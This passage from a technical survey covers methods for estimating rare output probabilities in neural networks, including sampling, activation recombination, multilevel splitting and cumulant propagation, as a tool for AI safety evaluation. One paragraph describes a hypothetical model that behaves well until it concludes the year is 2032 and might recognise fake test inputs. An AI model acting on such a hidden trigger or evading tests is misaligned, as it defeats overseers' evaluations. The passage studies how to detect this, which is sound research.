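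The two-neuron network from the start, with its threshold at 8, is a useful test because its two parts are independent. The event has a probability of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, so naive sampling with 65,536 runs has a 99.95% chance of finding no hits. Pairing every output of the first neuron from those runs with every output of the second gives 33 hits on average, with only about a 5% chance of none. But the relative error is still about 180%, because the same few unusually large outputs appear in most of the hits. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 21 million runs with this method, compared with about 13 billion for naive sampling.

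### The comparison on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared these two methods with their importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS. They used three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words and Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the eligible tokens if there were fewer. Only the hexadecimal strings had fewer, with 159 on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model. This gave 5,926 estimation problems.

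Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs. The reference values for the rarest tokens are based on only about four hits, and counts reported by Parulekar and Liu imply that about 22% of all 5,926 reference values are based on fewer than 20 hits.

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss on the 4-layer model, after the fitted correction that Wu and Hilton applied to every method. The last two columns give the error that would produce each loss if every estimate were off by the same factor. For example, a method whose estimates were all 3.8 times too low would have the same loss as MHIS.

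| Method | Average loss | Equivalent to always being too low by | Or too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.62 | 5.3 times | 37 times |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.48 | 5.1 times | 31 times |
| QLD | 2.16 | 4.7 times | 23 times |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 3.8 times | 11 times |

The constant estimate gives every token the same probability, so it doesn't show which tokens are rarer. Hilton notes that naive sampling does little better at such low probabilities. The Gaussian baseline improves on the constant only slightly. QLD achieves about 40% of the improvement that MHIS does, and both importance sampling methods outperform QLD.

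In Parulekar and Liu's later comparison, which counted estimates of zero in full, QLD did better than both ITGIS and MHIS. Once the activations have been collected, QLD also needs much less compute, because it reuses the same sample for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS have to run a new search for each one.

### Why more samples stop helping

Wu and Hilton also varied the budget and found that QLD's performance reaches a plateau. Increasing n reduces the error from random sampling but not the error from ignoring the dependence between a and b. As n grows, QLD converges to the probability that t would win if a and b were independent, which may be far from the true probability.

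Treating uncorrelated parts as independent can assign a positive probability to an impossible output. For example, suppose a is a standard Gaussian and b = (a² − 1)/√2, so that b is high whenever a is far from zero in either direction. Both have variance 1, and they are uncorrelated because positive and negative values of a cancel out. Suppose also that a raises the target token's logit, b raises a competitor's, and the target wins when a − b > 4. This is impossible, because a − b is at most about 1.06. But a method that recombines the parts will pair large values of a with small values of b from other inputs, so its estimate will converge to about 0.0002 instead of 0 as the sample grows.

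QLD's tendency to overestimate on the language models may have a similar cause. Parulekar and Liu point out that language models are known to have extreme values in a few activation dimensions, and that this structure can survive whitening and make the parts dependent. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Christiano and colleagues, proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An evaluator who knows that QLD overestimates rare tokens can predict its errors, so by this standard QLD leaves out a connection that a better estimator would use.

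### Cases where a search cannot succeed

Wu and Hilton accept that importance sampling performed best in their experiments, but argue that it must fail in some cases that an independence argument can handle, such as the model that outputs SHA-256 hashes.

Christiano and colleagues explain why the output bits of SHA-256 can be treated as fair coin flips. The function consists of many simple operations on bits. If the inputs to each operation are independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is each output bit. The same reasoning also gives an estimate of the chance that at least one 256-bit input has a hash of all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, and if their hashes are independent, the chance is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

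Hilton gives an example closer to the concerns of AI safety. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise they are fake. An evaluator who examines the network might instead find three neurons that each check a different detail, such as the president's name, and see that the model misbehaves only when all three fire. She could randomise these details in the input distribution, estimate how often each neuron fires, and multiply the results, without needing an article that convinces the model. Her estimate would apply only to the randomised articles, because in real articles from 2032 all the details would be right together and the neurons would not fire independently.

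These examples support the general strategy more than they support QLD. QLD divides the activation into only two parts and needs at least one successful combination to return a positive estimate. With 65,536 samples, its smallest positive estimate is 1/65,536², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would return zero for a particular SHA-256 hash, just as a search would. QLD also uses only the final activations. If a trigger never appears in the sample and leaves no trace in those activations, recombining them won't reveal it.

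### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), replaces the recombination step with multilevel splitting. It whitens 65,536 sampled activations as QLD does, but then searches among activation vectors that may not have come from any input. It scores each vector by the target token's logit minus the largest other logit.

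The search requires an estimate of how likely each activation vector is. GA-AMLS assumes that the 512 whitened coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has much heavier tails. A value above 6 has a probability of about one in 1,100, compared with one in a billion for a standard Gaussian.

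The method starts with 2,000 of the sampled activations. At each level it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy 900 times. Writing π for the assumed density, u for the current vector and ξ for a vector of standard Gaussian noise, each move proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ.

The gradient in the middle term pushes the vector towards more likely activations, and h controls the size of the step. GA-AMLS rejects any proposal whose score is below the current level, and it accepts or rejects the others by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. As the level rises, the activations move towards the target token. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, or roughly 40 million proposed moves. Each move requires computing only the last step of the network, from activation to logits.

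With α = 1.5, the loss treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. Averaged over the three models, GA-AMLS had a lower loss in this setting than QLD and both importance sampling methods on seven of the eight input distributions. The exception was the hexadecimal strings, which largely explain why GA-AMLS nearly tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. Without them, the average losses on that model would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

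GA-AMLS fell behind QLD at α = 2 because a few of its estimates were far too low, and these errors seem to come mainly from the assumed distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy its tails were and counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, using 12 tokens from each of three input distributions on the 2-layer model. For the hexadecimal strings, this happened for 92% of tokens with a Gaussian, 50% with 10 degrees of freedom, 8% with 5 and none with 3. Changing the tails made little difference for the other two input distributions. Replacing the independent coordinates with a distribution in which they tend to be extreme together also removed the 8%, but that was only one token out of 12.

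GA-AMLS therefore still depends on independence, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. In one respect it assumes more than QLD. QLD treats one direction as independent of the other 511, but it takes every b from a real activation, which preserves any dependence among those 511 coordinates. GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent and also assumes the shape of their distribution. Its advantage is that the assumption is explicit, so a researcher can replace it with a better one.

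GA-AMLS is also slower, taking 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods. Parulekar and Liu count about 40 times as many arithmetic operations for GA-AMLS as for MHIS. Some of its lead over importance sampling may therefore come from the extra computation. Extra computation is less likely to explain its lead over QLD, since QLD would gain little from having more.

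Both methods also have the problem that a synthetic activation may not correspond to any possible text. An estimator could count a region of activation space as dangerous even if no prompt leads there. Fitting the distribution to real activations reduces this risk but does not remove it. The estimator also gives the evaluator no failing prompt to check. Neither method accounts for how the earlier layers produced the activations, although those layers determine which combinations can occur. Hilton says the methods he hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

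## Carrying means and covariances through the layers

An evaluator who has a network's weights can start from the input distribution, rather than the final activations, and estimate how each layer's activations are distributed without running the network on any inputs. The simplest version tracks the mean and variance of every neuron in a layer and the covariance of every pair (the average product of their deviations from their means). The rarity of the target event affects the accuracy of this method but not the amount of computation it needs.

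### Through the weights, then through a ReLU

Let μ be the vector of means and Σ the table of covariances, with the variances on its diagonal. At a linear layer with weights W, the new mean and covariance are

Wμ and WΣWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. If the layer also adds a fixed vector, the mean shifts by that vector and the covariance stays the same. Both formulas are exact for any distribution.

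A ReLU is harder, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of its input z. The usual approach is to treat z as Gaussian with the mean μ and variance σ² just calculated. Wu notes that this is the closest Gaussian to the true distribution as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The new mean and variance are then one-dimensional integrals with known solutions. Write a = μ/σ, φ for the standard Gaussian density, and Φ(a) = 1 − Q(a) for the probability that a standard Gaussian is below a. Then

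new mean m = μΦ(a) + σφ(a)

new variance = (μ² + σ²)Φ(a) + μσφ(a) − m².

For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the new mean is φ(0), or about 0.399, and the new variance is ½ − 0.399², or about 0.341.

The covariance between two neurons i and j involves a two-dimensional integral, but there is a simple approximation:

new covariance ≈ Φ(aᵢ) Φ(aⱼ) × old covariance.

A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so Φ(aᵢ) is its average slope, and a small fluctuation that the two neurons share shrinks by the two average slopes. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series whose first term is this rule. For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the series begins

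ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The first term alone is about 2% too low at ρ = 1/16, 14% too low at ρ = 0.5, and 27% too low at ρ = 1. A neuron paired with itself has ρ = 1, so the variances need their own formula.

### Covariance propagation as an algorithm

Put together, these steps make up covariance propagation:

1. Start with the mean and covariance of the input distribution.
2. At each linear layer, replace μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ.
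3. At each ReLU layer, calculate the new mean and variance of every neuron from the Gaussian formulas.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the product of their average slopes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the output.

If the network's inputs are Gaussian, the inputs to the first ReLU layer are exactly Gaussian too, so the Gaussian assumption introduces no error until the second ReLU layer. In a layer with n neurons, step 2 requires on the order of n³ multiplications. Running one input through the layer requires n², so the whole calculation takes about as much compute as running a few times n inputs through the network.

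### Reading off a rare probability

To estimate the probability that a number z inside the network exceeds a threshold τ, the evaluator replaces the last activation function with one that returns 1 if z > τ and 0 otherwise. The average of that function is the probability she wants. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

Q((τ − μ)/σ).

The estimate depends on whether the threshold is applied before or after the ReLU. Wu's example of a network that sampling can't distinguish from zero is ReLU(x − 10), where x is a standard Gaussian. The output exceeds 1 exactly when x − 10 does. Since x − 10 is Gaussian, the formula gives the correct probability, Q(11), which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Fitting a Gaussian to the mean and variance of the ReLU's output would instead give an estimate that is zero for all practical purposes.

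In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) suggest using the same procedure to estimate how often random noise makes a classifier rank a particular wrong class above the correct one. The difference between two logits is a weighted sum, so its mean and variance follow from μ and Σ. But a token has the highest logit only if its logit exceeds every other token's, and a single Q cannot express the probability of that.

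The last step is much like Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference. Both assume a Gaussian to estimate the tail, but here the mean and variance come from the weights instead of from samples.

### The two-neuron network again

The mean and variance can be computed exactly for the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Each ReLU's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The two outputs are independent, so their sum has mean 0.798, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826.

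A threshold of 4 is (4 − 0.798)/0.826, or about 3.88, standard deviations above the mean, so the Gaussian estimate of the probability of exceeding it is Q(3.88), about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is 0.0024, about 45 times higher. At a threshold of 8, the true probability is nearly six billion times higher than the estimate.

The ReLUs reduce the variance by setting negative inputs to zero. Without them, the output would be x₁ + x₂, with a variance of 2. But large outputs come almost entirely from cases where both inputs are positive, and in those cases the output still equals x₁ + x₂. The upper tail therefore falls off like that of a Gaussian with variance 2, while the fitted Gaussian has a variance of 0.682. The fitted Gaussian also gives a 17% chance to negative outputs, which are impossible.

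No other formula based on the mean and variance alone could fix this, because quantities with the same mean and variance can have different tails. A quantity that is −0.03 half the time and 1.62 the other half has the same mean and variance as this output, but it never exceeds 4. Another quantity with the same mean and variance is 4 (or slightly above) with probability 6.2% and 0.585 otherwise.

### Why wide layers look nearly Gaussian

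The two-neuron network is a harsh test because it adds only two terms. In a wide layer, each neuron receives a weighted sum of hundreds of activations, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the weights are random and independent, the departures from a Gaussian shrink as the layer gets wider, the largest of them in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

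Adding 256 independent ReLUs instead of 2 shows how much this helps. The table compares the two sums at the same distances from their means. (The true probabilities for 256 neurons come from a saddlepoint approximation, a standard method for the tails of sums.)

| Neurons added | Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | Gaussian tail | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
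| 2 | 3.88 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 |
| 256 | 3.88 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8.72 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.7 billion |
| 256 | 8.72 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2,600 |

The central limit theorem describes the bulk of the distribution, but at a fixed width the relative error grows without limit further into the tail. A width that is large enough for a one-in-ten-thousand event may be far too small for a much rarer one.

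Width also helps little if a few neurons dominate. If one of the 256 ReLUs has a weight of 16 and the rest have a weight of 1, that one neuron supplies half of the variance. The Gaussian tail probability at 3.88 standard deviations is then about 18 times too low, instead of 2.3 times.

Training can make neurons dependent in ways that random weights would not. If 256 neurons have all learned to respond to the same feature, their average has the distribution of a single neuron, however wide the layer is. A trained network may also contain a neuron that outputs zero on almost every input. If it outputs 1,000 on one input in a billion and zero otherwise, its variance is only about 0.001, so it hardly affects Σ. Under a Gaussian with that variance, an output of 500 is nearly 16,000 standard deviations from the mean. If that neuron triggers the dangerous behaviour, covariance propagation will drastically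 underestimate the behaviour's probability.

The Gaussian approximation can also overestimate a probability. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next layer detects values above 3. The hidden value never exceeds 3, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, both 1, does so with probability Q(2), or about 2.3%.

### From belief networks to residual networks

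Most of the researchers who developed these calculations were not trying to estimate rare-event probabilities. *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1999) gives the ReLU mean and variance formulas for networks whose units are random. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) carries means and variances through modern networks to estimate the uncertainty of their outputs.

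Gast and Roth left out the covariances, which greatly reduces the computation but can make a tail estimate badly wrong. If 100 neurons each copy the same standard Gaussian input, their average exceeds 1 with probability 0.16. Ignoring the covariances would give the average a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the estimated probability would be Q(10), or about 10⁻²³.

*Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input* (Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, 2018) gave a closed formula for the covariance of two ReLU outputs, but only for inputs with mean zero. It handled deeper networks by approximating them with simpler piecewise-linear ones, and used the results to measure how sensitive image classifiers are to noise. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced an approximation of the covariance for inputs with other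 means, to help train networks with random weights.

Fischer and colleagues studied how much of a network's processing depends on means and covariances by tracking both through trained networks. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and on a version of XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Means and covariances accounted for most of the processing in the internal layers, while the first layer also picked up more complex patterns in the data. This is encouraging for the Gaussian approximation in trained networks. However, they judged the networks by squared error, which depends only on the mean and variance of the output, so a network could look almost perfectly Gaussian by that measure even if the tail of its output distribution were far from Gaussian.

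Wright and colleagues derived a series that no longer requires zero means and also applies to other activation functions. They tested it on pairs of ReLU inputs with correlation 0.5 and means from −5 to 5. The largest error in the covariance was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for the 2019 approximation.

They also tested whole networks, including one trained to recognise handwritten digits, with random Gaussian noise added to each image. For each of the ten logits, the variance measured from 75,000 samples was on average within 1% of the calculated variance. With the method of Bibi and colleagues, the measured variance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the calculated variance. A 1% error in the variance changes the Gaussian estimate of the probability of a six-standard-deviation event by only about 20%, so after this work the shape of the tail was likely to be the larger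 problem. Wright and colleagues did not test tail probabilities.

The approach's accuracy in deeper networks is less clear. Wright and colleagues' variances were within about 2% of the sampled variances in random networks with eight fully connected layers. But *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports that errors compound from layer to layer, and that the 2019 method's output distribution is significantly distorted after five layers. That method uses a cruder covariance and is meant for networks with random weights, which may explain some of the difference.

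### Exact covariances

Kuang and Lin completed this part of the work by finding exact covariance formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The formulas also cover residual layers, such as those in transformers, which add their input to their output. They are exact for Gaussian inputs, so the Gaussian assumption remains. They also contain the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given values, which Wu notes has to be computed numerically. Wu and colleagues expect the improvement over the simple slope rule to have little effect for wide random networks. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) already uses the exact GELU formula.

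Kuang and Lin drew one network from each of 36 families of random networks and tested each with three input distributions, with small, medium and large variance. They compared their method with linearisation, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the mean input, and with two versions of the unscented transform, which runs a few chosen inputs through the network and estimates the mean and covariance from the results. For the large-variance inputs, the KL divergence was a median of about 340 times theirs for linearisation, and 33 and 2,000 times theirs for the two unscented versions. For the small-variance inputs, their method beat linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

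In a second test, they used networks with one hidden layer and random weights, trained on eleven standard regression datasets. On the two datasets they highlight, Wright and colleagues' series became more accurate with each added term, up to five, but the exact formulas were still more accurate.

These are large improvements, but the KL scores measure only the accuracy of the means and covariances, because the reference is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the true output distribution, rather than that distribution itself. The two-neuron network would get a perfect score even though its tail estimate is 45 times too low. Kuang and Lin also measured the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, which reflects its shape. But that distance is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so an error in a one-in-a-billion event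 barely changes it.

They also prove that as the input variance shrinks, their method's error falls with the square of the variance, while the error of linearisation generally falls only in proportion to the variance. The proof applies only to smooth activation functions and to errors in the averages of smooth functions of the output, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks or the probability of crossing a sharp threshold.

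Language models pose a more basic obstacle. Transformers combine information from different tokens using attention, which relies on the softmax function to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Each proportion depends on all the scores, so formulas for functions that act on one neuron at a time do not apply. Kuang and Lin list exact moment matching for softmax as an open problem.

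## Adding higher cumulants to describe the tail

A better tail estimate needs more information about the distribution than its mean and variance, and higher cumulants provide it. Cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution. The first two are the mean and variance, and the rest measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

### Cumulants and skewness

The partition formula defines them. To get the average of a product of several quantities, list every way of dividing the quantities into groups, multiply together the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For a single quantity X with cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, the first three lines are

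E[X] = κ₁

E[X²] = κ₂ + κ₁²

E[X³] = κ₃ + 3κ₂κ₁ + κ₁³.

The 3 in the last line is the number of ways to divide three items into a pair and a single item. Each line contains one new cumulant, so it determines that cumulant's value. κ₁ is the mean, κ₂ is the variance, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. κ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. For a Gaussian these two terms are equal, so κ₄ is zero. Every other cumulant of a Gaussian from the third onwards is also zero.

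The same formula gives joint cumulants of different quantities. The joint cumulant of X and Y is their covariance, and that of X, Y and Z is the average product of their deviations from their means. Cumulants suit neural networks because each cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their corresponding cumulants.

Skewness is κ₃/σ³, where σ is the standard deviation. A positive skewness usually means a heavier upper tail. If a quantity has skewness s, a standard correction estimates the probability that it lies more than t standard deviations above its mean as

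Q(t) + (s/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

In the two-neuron network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), each ReLU's output has a third cumulant of 0.326. The outputs are independent, so their sum has a third cumulant of 0.653 and a skewness of 0.653/0.826³, or about 1.16. A threshold of 4 is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean. Correcting for this skewness adds 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the Gaussian estimate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true probability is 0.0024, so the corrected estimate is too low by a factor of 3.7, compared with 45 for the Gaussian estimate.

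### Where the series breaks down

Skewness gives the first term of an Edgeworth series. The next term adds the fourth cumulant and the square of the skewness, which are grouped because, as more independent variables are summed, both shrink at the same rate. The term after that adds the fifth cumulant and further products of lower cumulants. The table continues the two-neuron example.

| Correction up to | Estimate at threshold 4 | Error | Estimate at threshold 8 | Error |
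|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance only | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 times too low | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.7 billion times too low |
| Skewness | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 times too low | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 44 million times too low |
| Fourth cumulant | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 9% too high | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 740,000 times too low |
| Fifth cumulant | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 42% too high | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 21,000 times too low |

Adding the fifth cumulant makes the estimate worse at threshold 4. Cumulant series like this one are often asymptotic: the first few terms improve the estimate, but the sum doesn't converge to the right value as more are added.

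At threshold 8, each correction improves the estimate, but even the best estimate is far from the true probability. Each correction is φ(t) multiplied by a polynomial in t, while the true tail falls like that of a Gaussian with a larger variance. The ratio of the true tail to φ(t) therefore grows exponentially in t², and no fixed number of polynomial terms can match this growth as t increases.

The estimate can even be negative. For example, if a quantity has a skewness of −0.2 and the threshold is five standard deviations above its mean, Q(5) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the correction is (−0.2/6) × 24 × φ(5), or −1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is about −9 × 10⁻⁷. With this skewness, the formula gives a negative probability for every threshold beyond about 3.1 standard deviations. An evaluator can replace a negative estimate with zero, but she still won't know how small the probability is.

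The method works better on wide layers. The sum of 256 independent ReLUs has a skewness of only about 0.10. At 3.88 standard deviations, the correction brings the estimate from 2.3 times too low to within about 15% of the true value. At 8.72 standard deviations, the corrected estimate is still about 200 times too low, compared with 2,600 times without the correction.

### Hermite expansions and the diagram sum

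In a deep network, an algorithm has to compute the last layer's cumulants from the weights. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed cumulant propagation for computing cumulants in circuits of additions and multiplications. Wu and colleagues turned it into an algorithm for wide networks, in which the user picks the maximum order K of the cumulants. With K = 2 the algorithm is covariance propagation, and with K = 3 it also tracks the joint cumulant of every three neurons.

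The Gaussian input has a known mean and covariance and no higher cumulants. A linear layer is again exact. Each index of a cumulant table is multiplied by the weights, so the new third cumulant of neurons i, j and k is

Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ W_kγ κ[Xₐ, Xᵦ, X_γ],

summed over all neurons a, β and γ in the layer before.

For the activation function, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of particular polynomials. The first four Hermite polynomials are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Under a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so cutting the series short gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input,

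ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The kth Hermite coefficient is k! times the multiplier of the kth polynomial. The first coefficient is the function's average slope, which covariance propagation already used, and the second is its average curvature. The algorithm expands the function separately for each neuron, around a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance.

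A formula that Wu and colleagues call the diagram sum then combines these coefficients with the cumulants of the layer's inputs. To find the joint cumulant of several neurons' outputs:

1. Draw a circle for each neuron and put some number k of dots in it, to stand for the kth Hermite polynomial.
2. Divide all the dots into groups, which may span several circles.
3. Multiply the Hermite coefficients of the circles, each divided by its k!, by the joint cumulants of the inputs in each group.
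4. Add up the results for every possible drawing, except those that fall into unconnected pieces and those in which a group consists of one or two dots from the same circle.

Unconnected drawings represent products of lower cumulants, which a joint cumulant excludes by definition. The other exception avoids double counting, because each neuron's expansion already accounts for its mean and variance.

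The simplest drawing for two neurons has one dot in each circle and joins them. It gives the product of the two average slopes and the old covariance, which is the rule from covariance propagation. For three neurons i, j and k with Gaussian inputs, one of the simplest drawings puts two dots in circle i, and joins one to a dot in j and the other to a dot in k. It contributes

(curvature of i) × (slope of j) × (slope of k) × Σᵢⱼ × Σᵢₖ,

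where Σ is the covariance. A purely linear function has no curvature, so it would contribute nothing. The skewness correction has the same origin. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at t, the third Hermite coefficient is (t² − 1)φ(t), and a drawing with a single group of three dots multiplies it by s/3!.

### Why repeated neurons need separate treatment

The diagram sum has infinitely many terms, and the algorithm keeps only those that should be largest. In a wide random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n. A diagram with several links between them therefore contributes a small term, and the error from omitting it shrinks as the network gets wider.

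This argument fails when the same neuron appears twice. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width, so adding links does not make a drawing small. This is why the slope rule underestimates a ReLU's variance by 27%. Each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these variances, and the errors do not cancel because all of the variances are too low.

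Wu and colleagues use power cumulants to avoid the problem. They give the square and higher powers of the activation function their own Hermite expansions. They can then compute cumulants in which no neuron repeats, such as the joint cumulant of Xᵢ² and Xⱼ, and use the partition formula to convert these back to ordinary cumulants. For K = 2, this gives the separate variance formula that covariance propagation already uses.

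When K is odd, the method also keeps one number from the next order up. For K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances. For K = 3, it is the sum of the fourth cumulants in which neurons appear in matching pairs. Each of these cumulants is small, but there are enough of them that their sum matters.

They tested both changes by removing them. The mean squared error had fallen in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grew, but without the changes it stopped falling, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

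### The factorised version

A table of third cumulants for 256 neurons has 256³ entries, about 17 million, and updating it through a linear layer takes on the order of 256⁴ operations. But the expression above for a new third cumulant uses only pairwise covariances and a few numbers per neuron. An algorithm can therefore store the 256 × 256 tables that generate the third cumulants and pass those through the later layers instead of the full table. Each ReLU layer adds a new set of these tables.

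The factorised version gives the same final output as before. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, it reduces the largest term in the operation count for K = 3 from about 2.3n⁴L to 30n³L². Counting the next largest terms too, it uses about a fifth as many operations at width 256 with 4 hidden layers. It uses more operations if the network is deep and narrow enough.

### What the theorems guarantee

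Wu and colleagues prove two results about estimating a network's average output as its width n grows, for an error target ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Both results assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n.

The first theorem shows that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order

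n²/ε².

This only matches naive sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs at a cost of about n² each. The second theorem applies when ε² is no larger than order 1/n². The factorised version then takes time of order

n/ε²,

which beats sampling by a factor of the width.

These are worst cases over the choice of target error. An order-K calculation has a mean squared error of about 1/n^K and takes about n^(K+1) operations, or n^K when factorised. If the target is slightly below 1/n^(K−1), order K − 1 is not quite accurate enough, so the user has to run order K, which is far more accurate than needed. At a target of exactly 1/n^K, even the unfactorised version takes fewer operations than sampling by a factor of n.

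The guarantee averages over random weights, so the error for an individual network could be much larger. It also omits constants that depend on the depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error of a third-order calculation by about eight, while the sampling error would stay the same. ReLU is not a polynomial, so neither theorem covers it, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend the proofs to it.

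### Tests on random ReLU networks

The experiments used random ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers, widths from 4 to 256, and K from 1 to 4. The reference values came from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples per network. Wu and colleagues measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K could increase the error, much as the fifth cumulant did in the two-neuron example. Results were similar for the smooth activation functions GELU and tanh.

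Quasi-Monte Carlo is a stronger baseline than plain sampling. Wu and colleagues tested a standard version, scrambled Sobol sequences, and measured a gain of 1 to 10 times, but this was much smaller than the gain from cumulant propagation in networks with 2 or 4 hidden layers.

The method looks somewhat better when measured in FLOPs than in running time. The third cumulant of neurons i, j and k is the same in any order, so a full table stores most values six times. Wu and colleagues counted FLOPs as if their code avoided this repetition, but it did not. The code also spent most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it handled inefficiently. Measured by running time, the method still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but its performance relative to sampling was generally worse than in FLOPs. In a companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment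 Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that the algorithms often lose to sampling on running time. Better software could close much of that gap, since the FLOP counts are favourable.

### Deeper networks

Depth is a harder problem. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and launched a public contest in 2026 to improve on them. The first main phase used random networks with width 256 and 32 layers. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions for that phase close on 17 October 2026.

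Entrants have published their own measurements, which nobody has formally reviewed. One entrant's forum thread, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator*, compares second-order propagation with sampling at equal FLOPs. In 4-layer networks, the propagation error was 11% of the sampling error at width 64 and 1% at width 1,024. In 12-layer networks, it was 61% and 7% at the same widths. The increase with depth and the decrease with width both fit the conjecture that error depends on the ratio of depth to width.

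*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the first phase, reports that the gain of ARC's third-order code over an unstated baseline fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. Another entrant calculated the final average from exact moments and found that accuracy improved up to the fourth order and then declined.

The wider networks of the second phase suit the method much better. *Everything we tried*, by the entrant 504aldo, describes a factorised third-order estimator that a language model wrote under 504aldo's direction. The original version would have used 3.7 times the contest's compute budget, so much of the work went into compressing the tables from older layers. The final estimator's mean squared error was about 185 times lower than that of covariance propagation. 504aldo estimates that it beats sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which combines error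 and compute. But contestants estimate average outputs, so none of these results measures accuracy in the tail.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the tail on networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function at 3, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random networks and grouped the results by the true probability.

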